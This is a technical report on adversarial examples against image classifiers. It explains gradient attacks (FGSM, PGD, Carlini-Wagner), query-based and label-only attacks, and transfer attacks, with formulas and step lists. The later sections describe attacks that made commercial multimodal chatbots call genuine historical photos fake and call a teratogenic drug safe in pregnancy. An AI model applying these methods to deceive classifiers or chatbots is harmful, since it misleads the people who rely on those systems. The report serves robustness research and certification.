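# Adversarial examples: how easily they are made, why defences against them fail, and what this means for certifying machine-learning components

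## What is an adversarial example, and what would count as a defence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. In the usual illustration, an image classifier (a program that has learned from labelled pictures to name what a picture shows) correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then changes the pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice, and the classifier labels it as something else. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, and they are still studying it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the same panda example and a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

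The weakness matters wherever someone gains from a wrong answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions malicious files that pass a malware detector, advertisements that get past an ad-blocker, and sounds that a digital assistant takes for commands. The weakness also matters to anyone who has to vouch for the security of a product that contains such a model.

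### Pixels, scores and gradients

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in much of this research, are 32 by 32 pixels. Each of the 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per picture. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function, f, that takes such a list, x, and returns a score for each class, such as cat, truck or frog. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

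Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The loss is small when the correct class scores well above the others and large otherwise. Its gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if one parameter or pixel value increased slightly. A training program computes the slopes for the network's internal parameters and adjusts those parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead leave the parameters alone, compute the slopes for the pixels, and change the pixels slightly to increase the loss.

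*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, gives the standard formal definition. Let x be a picture and y its correct label. A perturbation, δ, is a list of changes, one for every number in x. It succeeds if the highest-scoring class in f(x + δ) is not y and δ is within an allowed set. This set is typically every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest size the attacker may use. ε should be small enough that y is still the correct label for every picture the attacker can produce. If ε were large enough to let the attacker paste a bus over the panda, "bus" would be the correct label for the new picture.

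### From spam filters to ostriches

Adversarial examples first became a practical problem in email. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that spammers beat filters by inserting words typical of legitimate mail. The filters they studied give each word a weight, positive if it suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail, and flag a message when the weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer therefore has a well-defined problem, which is to find the easiest set of word changes that brings the total below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm for solving it, assuming that the spammer knows all the weights. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who must first work out the filter from outside.

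A filter that adds up weights is a linear model, and for some years researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist attacks better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, attribute it instead to the attack, which suited linear models but was too simple for this one. Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013 despite the later posting. It presents an attack that follows the gradient of the detector's score while staying within a maximum distance from the original file. This attack easily evaded nonlinear detectors,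 including neural networks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while studying what deep networks learn from pictures, and gave it its name. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network classify a picture differently. Biggio and Roli report that the team expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible. In one demonstration, AlexNet, the network that had won the main image-recognition contest the year before, labelled a column of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

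In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a computed change of about 6% of the brightness range per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits barely readable, yet the network still got about half of them right. Tests with random noise will therefore miss the problem almost entirely. Szegedy and colleagues also found that the examples can fool other models. They computed changes on one network, strengthened them somewhat, and fed the results to a second network trained on entirely separate data. The second network got 43% of them wrong, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. An attack computed on one model and used against another is called a transfer attack.

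### How big is a small change?

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. For the 32-by-32 picture the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Croce and colleagues set the ℓ2 budget for such pictures at 0.5. An attacker could use all of it on one value and move that value by half the brightness range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two steps.

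Neither budget contains the other. A shift of eight steps in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while the single large change exceeds the ℓ∞ budget many times over. Calling a model "robust" therefore means very little without specifying a norm and a budget size.

Neither norm measures what a person sees. If the little picture contains a sharp edge between black and white, moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 255, roughly 32 times the ℓ∞ budget, but hardly anybody would notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the one-pixel shift as an example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They also reprint a set of pictures that all lie at the same ℓ2 distance from an original, though some look far closer to it than others. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial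 robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a small-norm change can erase an important edge and alter what a person perceives.

Habit explains part of the norms' popularity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found pixel norms in 27, half of which used them because other papers did. Based on experiments with human observers, it also cautioned against several substitutes, including distances that a neural network computes from its internal representation of a picture. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), however, found that one such distance, a learned one called LPIPS, tracked fairly well how readily people noticed an alteration. The disagreement is unsettled, and most of the field still uses norms.

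*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the 8/255 budget unrealistically strong, because simple detectors caught nearly all the pictures that a standard set of attacks had altered at that budget. The objection is fair as a point about stealth but weaker as a point about safety, since those attacks were not designed to evade a detector.

The best argument for using norms is that they allow a claim of robustness to be precise enough to refute. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but add that a model which fails within a small norm limit will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. However, a model that withstands attacks within the limit may still be fooled by a rotation, a crop or a sticker.

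### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A norm and a budget are one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as making a face-recognition system report a specific employee. Sometimes only one kind of mistake matters to the attacker. Someone trying to fool a virus scanner wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, and has little reason to get a harmless program flagged.

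A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and its defence. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters.

Carlini and colleagues justify the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that one should assume the enemy knows how the mechanism works. A defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Testing against a white-box attacker also saves work, because a defence that withstands one also withstands a black-box attacker, while the reverse does not hold.

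Laboratory practice and real crime differ most in what the attacker may change. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or add a thick border, because the viewers want to see the match and will tolerate the changes. A malware author can write any code that still does the damage. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and they found no compelling case. Biggio and Roli similarly criticise the belief that adversarial examples should be changed as little as possible, since an attacker who can make larger changes will use them to increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

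A threat model constrains the attacker as well as the defender. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, then in Carlini and colleagues' view an attack outside that limit does not break the defence, though it may well show that the claim was of little practical use.

### Surviving attacks and proving robustness

Two percentages summarise most experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. In 2021 the top entry in the RobustBench ranking had a clean accuracy of 92.23% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 66.56% under a budget of 8/255.

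The second number is an upper bound. When an attack fails on a picture, a better attack might still succeed, so further work can only lower the figure. Calculating the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Random sampling does not help either, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker could find by searching for them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs a million random trials on it has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

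This is why they call robustness a "negative goal". The defender has to show that no attack works, but experiments can only show that particular attacks failed. That evidence is worth something if it includes adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. Šrndić and Laskov's 0.025% figure came from an evaluation without adaptive attacks.

The alternative is a robustness certificate, a mathematical proof that no change to a given input within a stated budget can change the model's answer. The share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, though according to Croce and colleagues it is often far below the true figure. The true figure lies between this lower bound and the model's accuracy under the attacks tried so far, which is an upper bound.

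Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that different evidence refutes each kind of claim. One counterexample within the budget refutes a certificate, but not a reported robust accuracy of 90%, which already allows for failures on one input in ten. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how easily an attack succeeds on the most vulnerable inputs, which matters to an attacker who can choose the input.

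### Two meanings of "certify"

The word "certify" has a second meaning. A security certification is an institution's formal finding that a component meets stated security requirements, whereas a robustness certificate concerns one model, one input and one budget. Even if a manufacturer held a robustness certificate for every picture in a test set, an institution would still have to ask about the pictures the component will process next year, about alterations that no norm captures, and about whether someone had tampered with the training data. An institution can also certify a component without a theorem, based on tests and documents.

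Vassilev and colleagues compare machine learning unfavourably with cryptography, where designers can often prove security under stated conditions. Widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and people adopt many of the protections around them because the protections appear to work.

This report therefore examines three claims. The first is that attacks are easy, requiring little skill, computing power or access to the model. The second is that defences are weak, because most published ones failed when someone seriously tried to break them, and the rest give partial protection against small changes to the input. The third is that these facts limit what certifiers can claim about the security of a machine-learning component. This third claim needs a separate argument, since institutions already certify safes that a burglar can open given enough time.

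## How does an attacker who has the model compute one?

A white-box attacker computes an adversarial example with the same calculation that trained the network, but applies it to the picture instead of the parameters. Why this works so well is easiest to see in a classifier simple enough to work out by hand.

### A linear classifier in numbers

Suppose a linear classifier separates cats from everything else in 32-by-32 colour pictures. It multiplies each of a picture's 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a cat scores 0.5. The attacker may change each value by up to ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

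Changing a single value by 8/255 shifts the score by only about 0.0003. But the attacker knows the sign of every weight, and can lower each value with a positive weight and raise each value with a negative one. All 3,072 changes then lower the score, by a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The score drops from 0.5 to −0.46, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat".

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, about half the shifts raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the score typically moves by 55 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, and the image is still classified as a cat. The attacker's version moves the score about 55 times as far without changing any pixel value by more than the coin tosses do.

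Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this in general form. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though the budget ε stays the same. If the weights are all the same size, the attacker's advantage over random noise is a factor of √n, or about 518 for a 299-by-299 colour photograph, which has 268,203 values.

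The effect is just as strong in a real linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, up or down according to its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read the shifted digits easily because the images are almost pure black and white, though a shift that large would ruin a photograph.

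### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights from which to read off the signs. Close to any particular picture, though, a linear function approximates the network's loss, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues based the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this approximation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss on picture x with correct label y, ∇ₓL is the list of slopes for the pixel values, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. In practice the attacker does the following:

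1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find how the loss depends on each pixel value. This procedure, backpropagation, is part of all the usual training software, and a single pass yields all 3,072 slopes.
3. Add ε to every value with a positive slope and subtract ε from every value with a negative one.
4. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still a valid picture.

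The method ignores how steep each slope is because an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately. If the linear approximation holds, the loss rises most when each value moves by the full allowance in its uphill direction. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead computes the loss for that label and moves the values to reduce it.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the budget permits. For a deep network it only approximates that change, but the approximation is often good enough. In the example that opens many papers on this subject, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a picture of a panda by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with the budget of 0.25, one of their neural networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with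 an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

None of this takes much skill. In UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, a University of Amsterdam course exercise, a nine-line function carries out the whole attack. Students run it on ResNet34, a photograph classifier that anyone can download, using 5,000 pictures from 1,000 classes. A change of about one brightness step out of 255 raises the error rate from 19.10% to 93.56%. Many of the mistakes are mild, such as labelling a tench as some other fish or a great white shark as a dugong. In Inkawhich's *Adversarial Example Generation*, a beginners' tutorial for the PyTorch software library, the attack function needs only four statements once the gradient is available. The complete script, which tests a digit classifier at six attack budgets and once without an attack, took Inkawhich under two and a half minutes to run.

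### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the slopes once, at the original picture, and then moves the full distance, but the slopes may change along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks depart from a straight line more along the FGSM direction than along a random one, so the straight-line approximation FGSM relies on is less accurate in the direction it moves.

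The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already done this when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's standard test under the name of projected gradient descent (PGD). They describe the attacker's task as a maximisation: among all perturbations δ that the budget allows, find the one that makes L(x + δ, y) largest. Each step of PGD follows the rule

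xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which replaces a picture that has gone over the budget with the nearest one that has not. For an ℓ∞ budget this only means clipping each value. Suppose a pixel value was originally 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The value may then be anywhere from 92 to 108. If it stands at 107 and the slope is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108.

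PGD also starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original picture. Following a gradient uphill leads to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest, so an attacker can run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

The loss of a deep network has a great many peaks, so PGD could stop at one much lower than the highest. Mądry and colleagues examined the peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The peaks were far apart but nearly all the same height, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. From these experiments they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that higher, isolated peaks may exist. The conjecture also assumes that following the gradients raises the loss, which a defence can prevent without removing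 any adversarial examples.

The extra steps matter most against a network that is already partly robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand attacks and then attacked it at a budget of 8/255. The network classified 56.1% of the pictures correctly after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

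### The smallest change: the Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD take the budget as given and raise the loss as far as they can. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem in much the same way in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner's advance was to find a version of it that standard optimisation software solves well. For the ℓ2 norm, their attack minimises

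‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small. The second penalises the picture for not yet getting the answer the attacker wants, class t:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Zᵢ is the network's score for class i. With κ set to 0, f is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score for class t, and it stays at zero once class t catches up. After that, only the size of the perturbation matters, so the program shrinks it until class t barely has the highest score. A larger κ makes the program look for a more confident misclassification.

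The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the program barely changes the picture and the attack fails; if it is too large, the program changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually the best choice, and they search for it in 20 rounds. To keep the pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and let the program adjust w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel.

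The choice of Z makes a surprisingly large difference. Most classifiers finish with a step called softmax, which turns the raw class scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. If a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 20 and the other a score of 0, the probability of the correct class is about 0.999999998. A change that cuts the lead from 20 to 19 is real progress for an attacker, but it lowers that probability by less than four billionths. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most such software uses, the probabilities before and after the change both round to exactly 1, and the computed slope is zero, so the attacker can't use it to choose the next change. The progress is still visible in the raw scores, which researchers call logits.

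Carlini and Wagner measured the effect for one loss computed from probabilities. Its average slope was about one millionth at the original picture and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. No single value of c suits both, because a c large enough to start the search soon makes f outweigh the distance term. They also compared two versions of the attack on handwritten digits that differed only in whether f used scores or probabilities. With randomly chosen target classes, the version with scores succeeded every time and the version with probabilities succeeded 44% of the time. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a milder case on a small CIFAR-10 network, where success fell from 100% to 88.62%. Anyone who tested that network with only the weaker version would have concluded that it resisted about 11% of the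 attacks, when those attacks failed only because of the attacker's formula.

Carlini and Wagner's changes can be so small that rounding the pixels to whole brightness steps weakens them, and the attack may then need a final search, adjusting one pixel value at a time, to restore their effect. They made Inception v3, a classifier of full-size photographs, give wrong answers by changing only the last binary digit of the pixel values, which is one step out of 255.

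### What the attacks cost

The natural unit of cost is one gradient computation, meaning one pass forwards through the network and one pass back.

| Attack | What it looks for | Gradient computations per picture |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A higher loss within the budget, in one step | 1 |
| PGD | The highest loss it can find within the budget | 20 in Mądry and colleagues' hardest CIFAR-10 test; 2,000 (100 steps from each of 20 starts) in their hardest digit test |
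| Carlini–Wagner | The smallest change that gives a chosen answer | Up to 200,000 (20 values of c, 10,000 steps each) |

Carlini and Wagner's figure is higher than their attack usually needs. In their tests, 1,000 steps were nearly always enough to come within 5% of the best result, which would reduce the total to 20,000 gradient computations. Training a network takes far more computation than any of these attacks. They trained their own CIFAR-10 network with 50 passes over about 50,000 training pictures, which makes some 2.5 million gradient computations. Their attack at its most thorough therefore takes about a twelfth as much computation as training the network did, and a 20-step PGD attack takes less than a hundred-thousandth.

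A defender gains little by making the attack slower to compute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

To program PGD, an attacker puts FGSM in a loop and adds a random start and one line for the clipping. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes more code, but its inventors put theirs online. The main hazard is getting a detail wrong. *AttackBench* (2024), which compared gradient attacks while allowing each the same number of passes through the model, found implementation faults that kept many of them from reaching better solutions, or from running at all. Such a bug delays a real attacker, but it can also make a weak model look strong when a developer tests it.

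### An undefended network gets everything wrong

*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes refined versions of PGD. The last row of its CIFAR-10 ranking is a network with ordinary training and no defence, included for comparison. This network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at ε = 8/255.

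Random guessing among the ten classes would get about 10% of the pictures right, so under attack this very accurate network does worse than guessing. Its clean accuracy did not predict this. Several of the defended networks higher in the ranking have lower clean accuracy but still classify around 70% of the pictures correctly under the same attacks.

### Is it fair to assume that the attacker has the model?

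All three attacks need the network's parameters, which an attacker may not have if a company keeps the model on its own servers. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on "very strong assumptions" and call black-box attacks more practical. They defend white-box testing as a way to find out how a system performs against the worst possible adversary.

For many models the assumption is true. The Amsterdam students attacked a network that anyone can download, and companies increasingly build products by adapting such public models. Anyone who buys a phone or car that runs a model also has that model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that white-box testing became so common because researchers habitually publish their models and defences.

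Where the model really is private, the usual reply is Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A company might offer to publish the design and keep the parameters as its key, but parameters make a poor key because they are hard to replace. If they leaked, the company would have to train the network again, and the new network may well make the same mistakes, since adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Some other secrets make poor keys because an attacker can work them out. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defender adds one fixed list of random numbers to a network's outputs, an attacker can recover the list by comparing the outputs with what they ought to be.

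Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption "conservative and realistic", because an attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute network and attack that instead. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, report from experience that defences that fail against white-box attackers tend to fail against black-box ones too. Keeping the model secret still makes the attack harder, and how much harder depends on what an outsider can learn from the model's answers alone.

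## How does an attacker fool a model it cannot see inside?

A black-box attacker can't run backpropagation without the network's parameters, so they have to find the gradient another way or manage without it. How hard that is depends on whether the model returns a score for every class or only the winning label. An attacker who has a similar model may not need the target's outputs at all.

### Measuring slopes from scores

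If a service returns scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. The attacker raises one pixel value by a tiny amount, submits the picture before and after the change, and divides the difference in score by the size of the change. Repeating this for every pixel value gives a result close to what backpropagation would have given, but it takes many queries. One full gradient takes 3,073 queries for a 32-by-32 picture and 268,204 for a 299-by-299 photograph. A 20-step PGD attack on the smaller picture takes more than 61,000.

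Attackers reduce the number of queries by changing all the pixel values at once. They add a faint random pattern to the whole picture, record how much the loss changes, and repeat this with other patterns. Then they average the patterns, weighting each by the change it caused, with a negative weight if the loss fell. The average points roughly in a direction that raises the loss. Vassilev and colleagues class this as zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

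An attacker often needs only a rough direction. In the linear cat classifier described earlier, getting every sign right lowers the score by 0.96, but a drop of 0.5 is enough. The attacker can achieve that with 76% of the signs right and the rest wrong, and random guessing already gets 50% right. A rough direction can also be enough against deep networks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which recovering the signs of the largest 20 to 30% of the slopes was enough for a success rate above 70%.

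### Finding the boundary from labels

Many commercial systems withhold the scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to privacy rules and the limits of mobile devices. The method above fails without scores, because the system nearly always still labels a slightly altered picture of a cat "cat", and the measured slope is then zero.

The label changes only at the decision boundary, the surface separating the pictures that the model labels "cat" from all the others. The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, starts with a picture that the model does not label "cat", such as a photograph of a truck, and gradually moves it towards a photograph of a cat. In each round, the attacker shifts the picture a little in a random direction, moves it slightly towards the cat photograph, and checks the model's label again. If the label is still not "cat", the attacker keeps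 the new version, and otherwise goes back to the previous one. After thousands of rounds, the picture looks like a cat to a person, but the model still labels it as something else.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, call this highly inefficient, because the attack makes almost no use of what earlier queries revealed. HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues published in 2020, uses that information. Each round goes as follows:

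1. Search along the straight line between the current picture and the original, halving the interval each time, until the picture sits almost on the boundary. Ten queries narrow its position to about a thousandth of the line.
2. Send in many copies of this picture, each with a different faint random pattern added. Some come back as "cat" and some do not. Average the patterns, counting those that gave "cat" as negative. The average points away from the cat region, roughly at right angles to the boundary.
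3. Take a step in that direction and return to the first step.

The second step recovers the direction of the gradient from the model's labels alone. It works only at the decision boundary, where adding a faint pattern to the input can change the label.

Other attacks search not for a point but for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the original photograph. Sign-OPT uses one query to test a direction slightly different from its current one. It goes as far in the new direction as it had to go in the current one to change the label, then asks the model for the label there. If the label is already wrong, the boundary is nearer in the new direction.

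RayS, another attack of this family, searches only directions that move every value up or down by the same amount, as FGSM does. It reverses the signs of these changes in one half of the picture, then in quarters and ever smaller blocks, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. Liu and colleagues prove that such a search approaches the FGSM pattern given enough queries.

Their own improvement is mostly a better starting pattern, which they build from the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail without using any queries. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average about 20 brightness steps away along this pattern, compared with about 90 along the starting pattern of the best previous attack. With only 50 queries per picture, their success rate was 32.5 percentage points higher than that attack's.

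### How many queries does it take?

Vassilev and colleagues write that recent techniques need "typically less than 1000" queries, citing one paper. That figure is too low for some common settings. Xu and colleagues ran label-only attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted an attack as successful when the altered image's ℓ2 distance from the original fell below a set limit. For a 299-by-299 picture the limit is 16.4, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about eight brightness steps. Against Inception-v4, the HopSkipJump attack's average distance was 44.5 after 2,000 queries and did not fall below the limit until between 6,000 and 8,000 queries. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, the average was still 19.5 after 20,000 queries.

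Xu and colleagues' method had the best result at 2,000 queries, an average distance of 9.9. It used the gradients of two other classifiers to choose which directions to try first. Without those classifiers, a version of the method averaged 46.6, no better than HopSkipJump.

A company can also try to detect an attack from its queries, by comparing each picture with earlier ones and looking for long runs of near-duplicates. A defence called Blacklight does this, though it detected none of Liu and colleagues' attacks. An attacker who works on another model avoids this check because the company never receives the near-duplicates.

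### Borrowing another model's gradient

In early work by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, the attacker sends pictures to the target, trains a substitute network to imitate its answers, and runs a white-box attack on the substitute. Often the attacker doesn't need to train a substitute, because attacks on a public model trained for a similar purpose transfer well enough to the target.

Part of the explanation is that networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries, so a change that crosses one network's boundary often crosses another's. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies that observed this. They also describe universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most pictures and that work across different network designs. Such patterns should not exist if each network's mistakes were unique to it. How well an attack transfers also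 depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the substitute is.

A gradient computed on one network partly reflects features specific to that network. Attackers therefore use several substitutes at once, since a change that fools all of them is more likely to exploit something they share. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested this on commercial models that accept both pictures and text. Using three public substitutes instead of one raised their attack's success rate from 6% to 44.5% against GPT-5.4, from 23% to 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6, and from 14% to 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash.

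### Commercial chatbots that misread pictures

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, asked what an attacker could do with such transfers. People now ask chatbots whether a news photograph is genuine or which of two products to buy, and they assume the chatbot is answering about the picture they see. An attacker who makes it answer about something else gets the chatbot itself to tell people something false.

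The attack relies on CLIP, a family of public models that match pictures with captions. Each CLIP model has one network for pictures and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training gives a photograph and a fitting caption similar embeddings. The attacker picks a source picture, which people will see, and a target, which can be another picture or a phrase. Standard projected gradient descent then changes the source to make its embedding as similar as possible to the target's, adding up the similarity over several CLIP models and keeping the change to each pixel within the budget.

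The budget was usually 8/255, and 32/255 for some pictures with a lot of text. Each attack ran for 15,000 steps and randomly distorted the picture along the way to make the result less dependent on any one model. Zhang and colleagues never had access to the commercial models' parameters. They chose not to invent a new algorithm, arguing that if the simplest attack works, the real threat can only be worse. They describe the techniques as more than a decade old, which is a slight exaggeration, since by their own references the attack on several models at once dates from 2016 and the random distortions from 2019.

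In one experiment, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing and the surrender of Japan, towards the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models, five times per photograph, whether the event was real. In another, they altered photographs of ten celebrities, each towards each of the other nine, making 90 pictures, and asked four models who the person was. The researchers left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of this test because those models decline to identify people.

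| Model | Called the historical event fake | Failed to name the true person | Named the attacker's chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 Pro Image Preview for events, 3.1 Pro for people) | 100.0% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |

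Each percentage in the first column is based on only 40 answers about eight pictures, so the ten-point gap between Qwen and Claude is a difference of four answers. The other two columns show that hiding an identity is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one.

Some individual cases are more worrying than the averages. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to make models mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models rated it safe to take during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. In a shopping test, every model chose a $440 watch over a $50 one. When the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to make models mistake it for a Rolex, every model recommended that watch instead. Most of the altered pictures also got past the content filters that they tested.

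Training a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because its answers would be reasonable if the picture showed the target. Web search may not help either, since Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

A further experiment suggests why these changes transfer so well between models. Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until its embedding matched the text "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. Another model can detect this faint version of the target even if its internal workings differ.

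### Where the attack fails

Zhang and colleagues chose their source and target pictures by hand. They say the examples are not cherry-picked, and the experiments with many pairs support this, but the rates do not describe randomly chosen pictures. However, a real attacker can also choose pictures, and can try several versions on a private account before publishing the one that works.

Text in an image makes the attack harder, probably because the models read it well. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but they still used the real text when asked what the article said. The drug packages needed the budget of 32/255 for the same reason, and a change that large is easier to notice.

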